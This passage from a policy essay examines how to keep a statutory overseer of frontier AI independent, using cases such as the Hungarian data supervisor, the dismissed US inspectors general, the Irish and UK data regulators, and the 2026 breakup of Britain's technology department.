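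Hungary was free to reorganise its institutions. Melchior Wathelet, the advocate general who advised the Court on the case, accepted this but said the change must not compromise the authority's independence. Hungary could have put Jóri in charge of the new authority until 2014, or delayed the change until he left.

When the Court ruled, Jóri's original term was in its final year. Péterfalvi had led the new authority for more than two years, and bringing Jóri back would have meant ending Péterfalvi's term early too. The ruling may have deterred other governments, but it came too late to restore the years Jóri had lost as supervisor.

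A British AI officer could not rely even on this remedy, because Britain has left the EU and Parliament can repeal any protection it has enacted. The statute creating the office could provide that the officer moves to any successor body for the rest of the term. Ministers could ask Parliament to repeal that clause too, but they would have to do so while the officer was still in post and able to object.

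### The American inspectors general: a breach without reinstatement

American inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside federal departments. Congress created the system in 1978, after Watergate. During his first term, President Trump dismissed inspectors general with little explanation beyond a loss of confidence, and in 2022 Congress tightened the rules. Presidents then had to give Congress 30 days' notice of a removal, with "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025).

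A notice requirement is much weaker than protected tenure. A president could still remove an inspector general at any time, provided he gave Congress his reasons a month in advance. The rule was meant to prevent quiet dismissals by giving Congress time to object while the inspector was still working.

On 24 January 2025, four days after Trump returned to office, 17 inspectors general received identical two-sentence emails that attributed their removal to "changing priorities". The 17 included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. Congress had received no notice. The departments then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. An AI inspector removed this way could lose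 access to a model and its test records halfway through an evaluation.

Eight of the inspectors sued in February. Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, opposed them in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, arguing that removal at will is the "overwhelming default rule" under the Constitution and that the exceptions do not cover inspectors general.

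On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the statute, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported that she did not consider the loss of 30 days' work irreparable harm, which an injunction requires. She added that the president could lawfully remove them again a month after reinstatement by giving the required notice and reasons.

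The inspectors could recover little because Congress had given them so little protection. If the statute had guaranteed them seven years in office, with removal only for misconduct, they would have lost years of work instead of 30 days, and the judge could not have relied on the same reasoning. Stronger protection thus improves the remedy as well as the deterrent. Whether Congress may grant such protection is much less clear. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president must be able to remove his "subordinates", and the reach of that term remains disputed (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, 2026).

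A duty to notify the legislature protects an officer only if the legislature is willing to defend that officer, and Congress made little use of the notice rule it had written. Senators asked Trump to supply the missing notice immediately, but he had not replied by the time of the ruling, according to CBS News. He had also nominated replacements at five of the eight plaintiffs' agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one of them.

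Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Slaughter*. In July 2026, eighteen months after the dismissals, she was still setting dates for the two sides to prepare their main arguments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Trump had also dismissed Mark Lee Greenblatt, the Interior Department's inspector general, who did not join the lawsuit. Greenblatt told Government Executive (2025) that he hoped the finding that the dismissals were illegal would lead to better protections.

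Maurene Comey, a dismissed federal prosecutor protected by civil service law, obtained more, though also late. According to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*, a different judge ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully dismissed her in July 2025. The judge reinstated her retroactively and awarded back pay up to 20 December, when she had accepted another job, but this could not restore the work she would have done in those months.

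Neither the emails nor the court's decision linked the dismissals to a particular report. Dismissing 17 people in one evening looks more like removing a previous administration's inspectors than punishing one of them for a finding. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a president can remove overseers despite a statute, but weak evidence that removable overseers keep quiet. Lawfare summarises a report that lists enforcement actions each of the dismissed inspectors took in the 2024 financial year, when the president could have removed any of them with a month's notice. Still, catching a dishonest contractor takes less courage than publishing something that embarrasses the president, and a list of completed cases leaves out any that an inspector decided not to open.

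### Canada: a commissioner inside the ministry

The Canadian government proposed an AI overseer with hardly any of these protections. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. The minister of innovation could have designated an official from their own department as AI and Data Commissioner. The commissioner's job would have been to support the minister in enforcing the Act, according to the law firm Blakes.

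The minister would thus have appointed the commissioner and could have dismissed them, even though the commissioner might need to contradict the minister. The minister's department would also have supplied the commissioner's staff and money. The post would have appeared in a statute, but a statute protects an officer only through its specific rules. The title could also have misled people, since many would assume that a commissioner is independent of the minister.

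One defence of the design is that it keeps responsibility clear. If the commissioner acts on the minister's behalf, the minister must answer to Parliament for poor enforcement and cannot blame an independent body. This is reasonable for decisions about acceptable risk but works less well for inspection, because a minister who has promised that Canadian AI is safe could also decide how hard the commissioner looks for evidence that it is unsafe.

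While the bill was before Parliament, the Conservatives objected that it lacked independent oversight and gave the minister too much power, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, gave a parliamentary committee the text of the government's amendments in November 2023, according to Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023). The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Since no commissioner took office, the case shows how a legislature can create an overseer without making it independent, but not how such an overseer would behave.

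### Starving the office, and remedies that come late

A government that cannot remove an officer can still underfund the office, and it may not need to announce a cut to do so. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, a budget fixed in cash terms would lose about a quarter of its buying power over a ten-year term. An AI overseer's costs could well rise faster than general prices, because new models tend to need longer and more elaborate tests. The officer would serve the full term but test fewer models each year.

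Budget pressure is also harder to challenge in court than a dismissal. Jóri and the inspectors general could point to the date they lost their posts and to a rule that somebody had broken. An underfunded officer usually has no such rule to cite. A judge cannot easily decide how much computing power an overseer should have, and governments cut budgets for many honest reasons. Steen Gade, the Danish agency head, resigned over funding, so there was no dismissal for a court to reverse.

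Britain keeps the decision on the Comptroller's budget away from the ministers whose departments the Comptroller audits. MPs on the Public Accounts Commission examine the budget request, and the Commons then votes on it. A government with a secure majority could still get its way, but only through a body that includes its opponents. For an AI officer, Parliament could go further by fixing a budget for several years at a time, with increases tied to the number of models the officer has to test. To reduce the officer's funding, ministers would then have to cut the budget openly or break a published formula.

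A statute could also prevent some of the damage from late remedies by keeping an officer in post, with full access, until a court has ruled on a disputed removal. Because the officer may really have behaved badly, a deputy might take over in serious cases, as long as the minister does not choose the deputy. A duty to publish test results within a fixed number of days would bind the officer's successor too, so ministers would gain less from dismissing an officer in the middle of an investigation.

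None of these measures would stop a government that is willing to ignore the law and has the legislature's support, so the premise should be more modest. Office-holders whom a government can quickly remove or defund have a reason to withhold unwelcome findings. Protected tenure weakens that reason to the extent that the legislature leaves the office alone, the budget is secure and courts can act before the term ends.

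### An officer who is wrong or idle

One objection to protected tenure is that it also protects officers who are bad at their jobs. An officer might exaggerate the dangers of a model, accept developers' assurances for years, or do almost nothing. Even a good appointment can become outdated because the field changes so fast. An officer who began a ten-year term in December 2016 would have started before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and would be leaving in December 2026.

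One way to expose an idle officer is to require by statute that the officer publish an annual account of which models the office tested, which it did not test and why, and defend it before a committee of MPs. The Comptroller's duty to consider the Public Accounts Committee's proposals is a mild version of this, because a Comptroller who keeps ignoring sensible proposals has to face the committee that made them. The committee still cannot order an examination, and an officer untroubled by criticism could put up with it until the term ends.

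The other answer is judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body stayed within its powers, followed a fair procedure and reached a decision that a reasonable body could have reached. A developer could ask a court to quash a finding if the officer had refused to hear its side or had ignored important evidence. Review is much less useful when the officer has made an honest mistake, since judges do not decide for themselves whether a model is dangerous and will usually let a wrong but reasonable conclusion stand. Developers can also afford long lawsuits, so easy access to review would let them delay unwelcome reports.

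Whether judicial review can remedy an officer's idleness depends on how the legislature has written the officer's duties. A court can order an official to perform a definite legal duty, but the Comptroller's "complete discretion" over whether to carry out an examination leaves a court very little to enforce. The clause that best protects an energetic Comptroller would therefore also protect a lazy one. Parliament could require an AI officer to examine every model above a stated level of capability, or publish reasons for not doing so, while giving the officer complete discretion over methods and conclusions.

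Parliament could also make persistent neglect of these duties a ground for removal. To keep ministers from using this ground against an officer whose findings they dislike, a judge or tribunal would first have to find that the neglect had occurred, and both Houses would then have to vote for removal. A shorter term would also limit the harm from a poor appointment. A non-renewable seven-year term would still outlast any single Parliament and would let the legislature choose someone with more recent knowledge of the technology three years sooner.

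## One head or several

Parliament could give an AI officer the protections of the Comptroller and Auditor General, such as a single ten-year term and removal only by a vote of both Houses. It could equally give them to each of three commissioners who decide together. If the two designs also had equal budgets and powers, they would differ only in how many people make the decisions, so supporters of a single officer would have to argue that one person should decide rather than three.

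### The case for one head

One person can decide faster than a committee. Paul Arnold, chief executive of Britain's data protection regulator, conceded while arguing for a board that having one commissioner in charge had let the regulator "move quickly" to open investigations and take enforcement action (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK's Data Watchdog Gets a Makeover to Match Growing Demands*, 2026). Speed would matter to an AI overseer, because a warning about a dangerous model is most useful before the model is released. But Arnold's board chooses which decisions to keep and leaves the rest to its executives, so a commission that did the same would be slower mainly on the few it kept. One of these might be whether to publicly accuse a large developer of hiding test results, where a second opinion could be worth the delay.

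A single head may also treat similar cases the same way. When the Home Office proposed one head for surveillance oversight, it argued that a senior judge with ultimate responsibility would "help ensure consistent standards", according to UK Parliament's *Draft Investigatory Powers Bill*, a committee report on the plan. An AI officer could likewise hold OpenAI and Google to the same threshold. But this consistency lasts only until the officer leaves. Arnold complained that each commissioner arrived with one vision for the regulator and that a successor could bring a different one five years later.

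The remaining advantage of a single head is that everyone knows whom to blame. The Independent Police Complaints Commission investigated complaints against the police in England and Wales. The *Independent review of IPCC governance* (2015) backed the commission's own plan to put a single head in charge and so create a "single, strong internal line of accountability". If three commissioners ignored a dangerous model, each could claim that the other two had outvoted them. A commission can remove most of this excuse by publishing how each member voted. The drawback of a single head is that an angry minister or developer also knows whom to pressure.

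British officials disagreed on whether an oversight body should have one head or several. According to UK Parliament records, the office that inspected the interception of communications was citing the police commission as a precedent for a new surveillance commission at about the time the police commission was planning to have a single head.

### The case for a commission

A government that dislikes a three-member commission has to remove at least two people to change its majority. If each removal needs a vote in both Houses, ministers must find a plausible case against each of them. But a legislature can still abolish the whole body, however many members it has. Parliament abolished three surveillance commissioners' offices with one Act in 2016.

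Commissions often have staggered terms, which end in different years so that one government does not choose every member. How much this helps depends on the length of the terms and hardly at all on the number of seats. If members serve ten years and vacancies fall at regular intervals, a government that lasts five years fills about half the seats, whether there are four or twelve. The same government would have about an even chance of appointing a single officer with a ten-year term, so staggering makes its influence more predictable without changing the average. A government that lasts ten years fills every post under either design.

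A commission should also be harder to capture than a single head, because a developer would have to win over a majority of its members. But it requires more appointments, each of which might go to somebody sympathetic to the industry. Commissioners can also be misled together if they rely on the same few companies for models and information.

A commission can include people with different expertise, such as a computer scientist who understands how a model can conceal its abilities and a biologist who can judge whether its laboratory advice would work. A single head can hire the same people as advisers. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees surveillance by the police and intelligence agencies, has a panel of six technical experts, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*. But advisers have no vote, so the head can ignore inconvenient advice.

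The last argument for a board is continuity. Arnold said a board would remove the "cliff edge" the regulator faced towards the end of each commissioner's term. A deputy can cover a gap of a few months, but may hesitate to begin a major case that the next officer might drop. Board members with staggered terms can plan further ahead, if they do not each leave the difficult work to the others.

### An illustration: willingness to act

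This calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose that a model is dangerous enough to justify official action, and that each holder of the duty is willing to act against its developer with a probability of 0.7. A single holder then acts with probability 0.70. If three holders make up their minds independently, the result depends on how many of them must agree:

- any one of three: 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973
- a majority of three: (3 × 0.7² × 0.3) + 0.7³ = 0.784
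- all three: 0.7³ = 0.343

Overseers can also act when they should not. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a harmless model, assuming each holder has a 0.1 probability of mistakenly acting against it.

| Who must agree | Chance of action, dangerous model | Chance of action, harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, alone | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| Any one of three | 0.973 | 0.271 |
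| A majority of three | 0.784 | 0.028 |
| All three | 0.343 | 0.001 |
| Three who always think alike, under any rule | 0.700 | 0.100 |

Three independent holders who vote by majority act against the dangerous model more often than a single holder does, and against the harmless one less than a third as often. If any member can act alone, they rarely fail to act against the dangerous model, but they act against the developer of the harmless one more than a quarter of the time.

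The benefit of majority voting disappears if members are timid. If each of three members would act with a probability of 0.4, a majority acts with a probability of 0.352, less often than a single member would. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described in 1785 how majority voting strengthens whichever way the individual voters already lean.

The benefit also depends on the members judging independently. If one government picks all three and they think alike, they decide as one person would, and every figure for the dangerous model returns to 0.70. If they think alike half the time and judge independently otherwise, the majority figure is 0.742.

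Moving from one holder to three under majority rule raises the chance of justified action by only 0.084. With three holders, the chance ranges from 0.343 to 0.973 depending on the decision rule. The decision rule and the source of appointments therefore matter more than the number of holders.

The same sums show the effect of a bad appointment, in this case a loyalist who never acts against developers. If the loyalist is the only officer, the chance of action falls to zero. If the loyalist holds one of three seats, the chance of majority action falls to 0.49, because both of the other members must be willing. A second loyalist reduces it to zero, as does a single loyalist if decisions must be unanimous.

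A statute could set a different rule for each task. Any one member could open an inspection, since an inspection that finds nothing does little harm. Any member could also publish a dissent, which would make it hard for two colleagues to suppress a test result. A formal finding against a developer could require a majority.

The legislature also has to decide what happens when the commissioners disagree about a release. The government's *Factsheet* (2015) describes the "double lock" in British surveillance law, under which a minister issues a warrant but it cannot take effect until a judge approves it. Either of them can therefore prevent surveillance. If a frontier model needed the approval of all three commissioners before its release, any one of them could block it, and the dangerous model in the illustration would stay off the market with a probability of 0.973. If blocking the release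 required all three to object, that probability would be 0.343.

### Three bodies that changed number

Regulators have switched from one head to several and from several to one. In each case, something else that affects a regulator's results changed at the same time, so nobody can attribute the later results to the number of heads alone.

| Body | Change | Main official reasons | What else changed |
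|---|---|---|---|
| UK surveillance oversight | three commissioners to one, 2017 | consistent standards | duties and promised resources |
| UK data protection | one commissioner to a board, 2026 | workload, resilience, range of views | powers of investigation and enforcement |
| Irish data protection | one commissioner to two in 2024 and three in 2025 | growing responsibilities | volume and complexity of cases |

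### Surveillance: from three commissioners to one

Until 2017, three retired senior judges shared the oversight of British surveillance. One dealt with the interception of communications, one with the intelligence agencies' other activities, and one with covert surveillance by public authorities. The prime minister appointed all three and received their reports. According to UK Parliament, David Anderson, who reviewed the country's terrorism laws, recorded complaints that the division of work caused confusion and left no commissioner well placed to judge whether surveillance was proportionate. Lord Judge, one of the three, told a parliamentary committee that he could not think "that anyone would have designed the present three-bodied system".

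The three judges had separate fields and took no decisions together, so they were not a commission. The complaints were about divided duties, and either a single officer or a commission would have resolved them. The parliamentary committee accepted the value of having a senior judge in charge, but said the judge could just as well lead a commission with its own legal powers and that it was unclear why the Home Office had chosen otherwise. Sir Mark Waller, the Intelligence Services Commissioner, was the only witness who worried about the merger itself. He thought the work might be too much for one person, and the committee replied that the new head could delegate.

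Parliament gave the job to an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, supported by other judges called Judicial Commissioners. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) opened on 1 September 2017 under Lord Justice Fulford, who promised a "consistent, rigorous and independent inspection regime" (IPCO, 2017). The following month it announced 13 Judicial Commissioners, who would review warrants. Because this system has one head but many decision-makers, it is an imperfect model for an AI officer who would make every important decision personally.

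The outgoing interception commissioner expected the merger to improve the quality and consistency of oversight, according to IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner*. His opinion carries some weight because the same reform abolished his office, but it was a prediction. Any later improvement could also have come from more money or new powers. The government's *Factsheet* had promised the new body "significantly greater resources", including technical and legal staff, and Fulford wrote in IPCO's first annual report that he had taken on substantial additional responsibilities.

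The Agent X affair is the best-known test of the single commissioner. Agent X was a violent neo-Nazi who worked as an informant for MI5, the domestic security service. MI5 told the courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that he was an agent, although one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that he was. Inspectors from the commissioner's office, IPCO, correctly concluded in a draft report that MI5 had departed from the policy. IPCO sent MI5 the draft for fact-checking in February 2023, and MI5 firmly denied the conclusion. Officials asked for documents in April, and the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, put the request in writing in December, according to IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Office*. The final report no longer contradicted MI5's false evidence, as the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* revealed.

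More commissioners might not have helped, since all of them would have relied on MI5's account. A right for one member to publish a dissent might have preserved the inspectors' original conclusion. An AI overseer would face the same difficulty if a developer disputed a draft finding and controlled the records that could settle the dispute.

Leveson's office published a much harsher report in July 2026. An investigation led by his deputy had found "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). A single head can publish findings that embarrass a powerful part of the state. But the prime minister had ordered this investigation, and Leveson had to wait for the prime minister's decision before publishing the report (IPCO, 2026). By then the BBC had exposed the falsehood, so the episode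 is weak evidence of what a commissioner would publish alone and against a government's wishes.

The commissioner also has weaker legal protection than the Comptroller. The draft bill provided for appointment by the prime minister and renewable three-year terms. The home secretary, Theresa May, defended prime ministerial appointment by pointing out that nobody had suggested that the existing commissioners lacked independence. Anderson, who held his own post on a renewable three-year term, told the committee that he did not know whether the prospect of renewal had affected the timing of any disputes he might have wanted with the home secretary, but "perhaps subconsciously it did". This is rare first-hand evidence that a renewable term can influence scrutiny. Anderson held his post alone, but a three-member commission would have the same problem if all its members hoped for reappointment.

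### The Information Commissioner becomes a board

Britain's data protection regulator moved from one head to several. The Information Commissioner was a corporation sole, a legal form in which one office-holder holds all the powers. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, those powers passed on 30 September 2026 to an Information Commission, whose members share responsibility for decisions, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*.

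Ministers mostly defended the change as good management. Lord Leong, speaking for the government in March 2026, said a board would bring "diversity and resilience" to decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026). He also said it would safeguard the regulator's independence, but the benefits he described had more to do with making good decisions than with resisting pressure. Arnold stressed the workload and called the idea of giving one person all the agency's responsibilities "almost preposterous".

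He said this at a conference on 25 February 2026, where the commissioner, John Edwards, also spoke about the coming change. Edwards was due to become the board's first chair, which would have kept him in charge through the transition. Hungary gave its data protection commissioner no such role when it abolished his office. On 26 February, Edwards stepped back from his duties while an independent investigator examined his behaviour at work. The investigator found a case to answer, and on 19 June the regulator confirmed that Edwards had resigned (ICO, 2026).

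For almost four months, then, the person who held every power under the law was not doing the job. The work continued because Edwards had delegated much of it, and Arnold, his deputy, took over the remaining duties when Edwards became formally unable to act. This weakens the continuity argument for a board, because good delegation did much of what a board would have done. Still, a deputy may have less authority than a commissioner to start a dispute with a government or a large company.

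The episode also exposed a conflict of interest in the single post. Because Edwards was accountable to Parliament and the regulator did not employ him, the technology department had to decide the next steps (ICO, 2026). The commissioner also oversees how government departments handle personal data, so the department was deciding the future of someone who regulated it. Nothing suggests that it abused this position. A commission would have the same conflict if ministers also decided what happened to its members.

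The gains in the illustration can shrink when one government makes all the first appointments. In July 2026 the government named seven non-executive members of the new board together. One of them, Scott McPherson, had been a director general in four government departments (Markson, 2026, *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs*). Arnold said that terms would be staggered, but this does not prevent one government from choosing all the first members. The seven may still think independently. A statute for an AI commission could make independent thinking more likely by letting Parliament or another body outside the government appoint some of the first members.

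The board also began with little continuity. It had an interim chief executive and no permanent chair, and it chose one of its members, Maggie Carver, as deputy chair to fill the gap while the culture department recruited a chair. She was still acting chair in late November, when the department launched an independent review of the regulator's culture, accountability and governance. The review is due to report in early 2027 and will also examine the Commission's relationship with the department, according to DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026). That relationship may affect the board's independence more than the board's size does.

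Two months is too short to show whether the board is bolder than a commissioner. The comparison will be difficult even after several years, because the 2025 Act also gave the regulator new powers. It can now compel witnesses to attend interviews and demand reports from approved experts, according to Mondaq's *What The ICO’s Transformation Into The Information Commission Means For Your Organisation* (2026). If the Commission brings more cases against technology companies, these powers may be the reason, rather than the change to a board.

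### Ireland: from one commissioner to three

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is one of the most important privacy regulators in the world, because it leads many of the EU's cases against Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have their European headquarters in the country. Helen Dixon was its only commissioner for about a decade, until February 2024.

Critics thought Dixon too gentle with the companies. In May 2023 the commission fined Meta a record €1.2 billion for unlawfully sending Europeans' data to the United States, but only after the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national regulators decide together, obliged it to. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had by then spent ten years on the case and sued the Irish regulator three times, according to *Plötzlich Facebook-Lobbyistin*, an article by the German news site Netzpolitik. Ulrich Kelber, formerly Germany's federal data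 protection commissioner, accused Dixon of deliberately delaying important cases. Outsiders cannot easily verify that charge, since a regulator may also be slow because it is careful or short of staff. But the fine shows that the power of other regulators to overrule a national one can matter more than how many people lead it.

In 2026 Dixon joined a law firm that had represented Meta in court against the commission. A two-year ban like the Comptroller's would have expired around the time she moved, so an AI officer might need a longer one.

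Two commissioners, Des Hogan and Dale Sunderland, took over in 2024. The government added a third, Niamh Sweeney, who began a five-year term on 13 October 2025. The official explanation was that the commission's responsibilities and scope were growing, according to Engadget's *A former Facebook lobbyist is now in charge*. Sweeney had spent six years at Meta, where she headed public policy for Facebook in Ireland and later worked on WhatsApp policy in Europe.

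More than 40 organisations wrote to the EU's justice commissioner to express "extreme concern" (PYMNTS, 2025). Later that month the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that the selection process had not adequately protected the regulator's independence. The council argued that EU law requires data protection authorities to be "above any suspicion of partiality" (The Record, *Former Meta lobbyist’s appointment to Irish data commission ‘conflict of interest’*). It also objected to a lack of technical experts on the selection panel (Law Society of Ireland, *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment*, 2025). One member of the panel that interviewed Sweeney had worked as a lawyer for big technology companies, and a rival candidate had complained about this (Irish Examiner, *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*).

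The justice department said it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment. The European Commission replied that it was "not empowered to take action" on such appointments, according to RTÉ. Hogan later told a parliamentary committee that the process was independent and that nobody would apply for jobs in the country if such criticisms were accepted, according to the Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases*. A former colleague argued that Sweeney's knowledge of the industry could make her a powerful asset to the regulator.

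Someone who has worked at Meta may know which internal records to ask for, but may also share the company's view of what is reasonable. A person's past employer does not determine their sympathies. *Former Twitter executive to become State’s next online safety commissioner* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ireland chose Sinéad McSweeney, another former technology executive, for the post. It adds that she had brought a High Court action against Twitter, which she settled in 2022. The objection to the selection panel is harder to dismiss, because a government can easily avoid that kind of doubt by choosing other interviewers.

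A disputed appointment matters less when there are three commissioners. If Sweeney's critics were right about her and the commissioners voted by majority, her two colleagues could still act against Meta. As the only commissioner, she could have stopped a case. But a government might also make a risky appointment to one of three seats that it would not make to a sole commissioner's post, and if it did so twice, the majority willing to act would be gone.

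The commission's output does not show whether three commissioners are tougher than one. In 2025 it completed four large inquiries and imposed about €531 million in fines, of which €530 million came from a single case against TikTok, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*. Sweeney was in office for less than three months of that year. New cases rose by 45 per cent to 16,160, but Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, attributed much of the increase to people using generative AI to write their complaints, according to Arthur Cox's *DPC Annual Report 2025 (Podcast)*. Fines are also a poor measure until the courts have ruled on them, and the large platforms have challenged all but two of theirs. A record of each commissioner's votes would be more useful because it would show whether the three ever disagreed and whether a former Meta executive voted differently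 in cases about Meta.

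## Duties shared among ministers

Ireland's three commissioners share their duty inside one organisation, with the same staff and files. Ministers who share a duty work in separate departments with their own officials, budgets and priorities, and a prime minister can reassign their responsibilities in a day. The case for a protected officer rests partly on the premise that when several holders divide a duty, nobody is held accountable for failing to perform it, but how far this is true depends on how they divide it.

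### Four ways to share a duty

Ministers have *divided tasks* when each does a different part of the work. One might arrange model testing while another collects incident reports. Trouble arises when a problem falls between two ministers' tasks, because each can honestly believe that it belongs to the other.

*Concurrent powers* are powers that two or more holders can each use alone. In British competition law, the Competition and Markets Authority and several sector regulators can enforce the same prohibitions, and they agree among themselves who takes each case. Without such an agreement, each may wait for another to act, or two may investigate the same company for the same conduct.

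A *joint decision* takes effect only when everyone who shares the power agrees, as with the double lock on British surveillance warrants. This requirement makes rash action less likely, but a business minister could block a warning about a model by not signing it.

Under a *lead minister with a coordinating committee*, one minister makes the decisions and answers to Parliament, while the others contribute information and objections. The committee may notice that the lead minister is doing nothing, but it cannot act in the minister's place.

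| Arrangement | Who can act on a dangerous model | Likely failure | Whom MPs can blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided tasks | the minister whose part covers it | the problem falls between two parts | that minister, if the boundaries are clear |
| Concurrent powers | any holder | each waits for another | all of them, so perhaps none |
| Joint decision | all holders together | one holder blocks action | whoever refused, if the refusal is public |
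| Lead minister with a committee | the lead minister | the lead minister does nothing | the lead minister |

The premise about answerability fits concurrent powers best and a lead minister hardly at all.

### "The Secretary of State"

British statutes usually give ministerial powers to "the Secretary of State", which in law is a single office that several people hold at once. Any of them can use the power unless the statute provides otherwise, but in practice the prime minister decides which of them does. If Parliament gave "the Secretary of State" a power to inspect OpenAI, the prime minister could assign it to the business secretary one year and the home secretary the next.

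Many transfers of responsibility between departments need only an announcement. In June 2025 Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, moved responsibility for public-sector cyber-security from the Cabinet Office to the technology department, and told MPs that the change was "effective immediately" (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*).

Other moves need a legal step, because a statute names a particular minister or because contracts and property belong to one. The Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 allows the government to transfer these powers, contracts and property by Order in Council, which ministers draft and the monarch formally approves. Parliament can usually annul a transfer order but cannot amend it. The order tends to come well after the change is announced. Rishi Sunak announced the technology department on 7 February 2023, but the order that settled the new departments' legal functions,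 *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), reached Parliament on 13 April and came into force on 3 May. Such orders can transfer quite serious powers. One article of the 2023 order gave the new business secretary the old one's power to offer immunity from prosecution.

AISI has no statute of its own, so Burnham could move it without an order or a vote. Moving the Comptroller and Auditor General's powers to a minister would take an Act of Parliament. Rules on dismissal don't provide this protection, because a prime minister who dislikes a unit's work can change its superiors without dismissing anyone in it.

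Reassigning a duty to another minister is also quicker than moving the staff and budgets that go with it. After the Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended putting fire safety under one Secretary of State, the government moved the Home Office's fire functions to the housing ministry in April 2025. The staff moved in July, and the last of the budgets in January 2026.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

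Burnham took office on 20 July 2026 and immediately began to break up the three-year-old technology department. The next day Jonathan Reynolds took his oath as Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Privy Council (2026) put his previous title, Business and Trade, in brackets after the new one, presumably because the legal name had not yet changed.

The Cabinet Office published the main division of functions on 22 July. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) added details from Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, which runs online public services.

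| Function | Where it went |
|---|---|
| AISI, AI strategy, use of AI in the public sector | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation, AI adoption and preparedness, frontier and emerging technologies | business department |
| Online safety, telecoms, the Government Digital Service and the government's AI incubator | culture department |

The digital service had been in the Cabinet Office until July 2024, so the culture department became its third home in two years.

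Reporting lines also multiplied at the centre of government. *AI to power change at the heart of government*, a press release of 24 July, describes an AI Taskforce led by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and chaired by Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant. Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. The Taskforce works from a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside the First Secretary of State, Louise Haigh. Responsibility for AISI moved to the same office.

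Narayan attends cabinet but is not a full member. His joint post, in the Cabinet Office and the business department, does not cover the digital service or online safety. Ball found it unclear how much of the government's AI work, if any, Narayan would oversee from day to day.

Parliament also had trouble finding out who was responsible for what. Two weeks after the announcement, ministers' portfolios were still unknown and nobody had explained where many of the civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*. The Commons committee that had scrutinised the technology department wrote to three secretaries of state to ask about this. Before July, an answer about the department's work needed only one minister's signature. On 8 September, the First Secretary of State, at the Cabinet Office, and her colleagues at the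 business and culture departments sent the committee a joint letter about the changes.

Some of the coordination has depended on individuals. Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer until the end of September, when she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In these roles she still connects the testers with the policymakers, but no rule requires her successors to do so.

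### The government's reasons and the critics' replies

Ministers argued that every department should deal with technology because it is not a separate sector of the economy. They also wanted AI near the prime minister. Their model was the Vaccine Taskforce, a small unit that obtained Covid vaccines for Britain in 2020 and was clearly accountable to the head of government. Some in industry supported Narayan's promotion. Mark Boost, who runs the cloud computing company Civo, welcomed the minister's "direct access to cabinet decisions" in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*.

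The most detailed criticism came from the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the technology department could consider AI together with computing infrastructure and the state's digital services, whereas three departments with wider briefs would find coordination much harder. She doubted that being at the centre of government would help by itself, because the digital service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. She wrote that Burnham had to demand clearer responsibilities if the new structure was to last.

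MPs on the committee had reached nearly the opposite view about the Cabinet Office: that it should have housed the digital service all along. But they also blamed the 2024 move for delays that had "hamstrung delivery" of the government's plans. Their chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that the new split could overload the departments receiving the work (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

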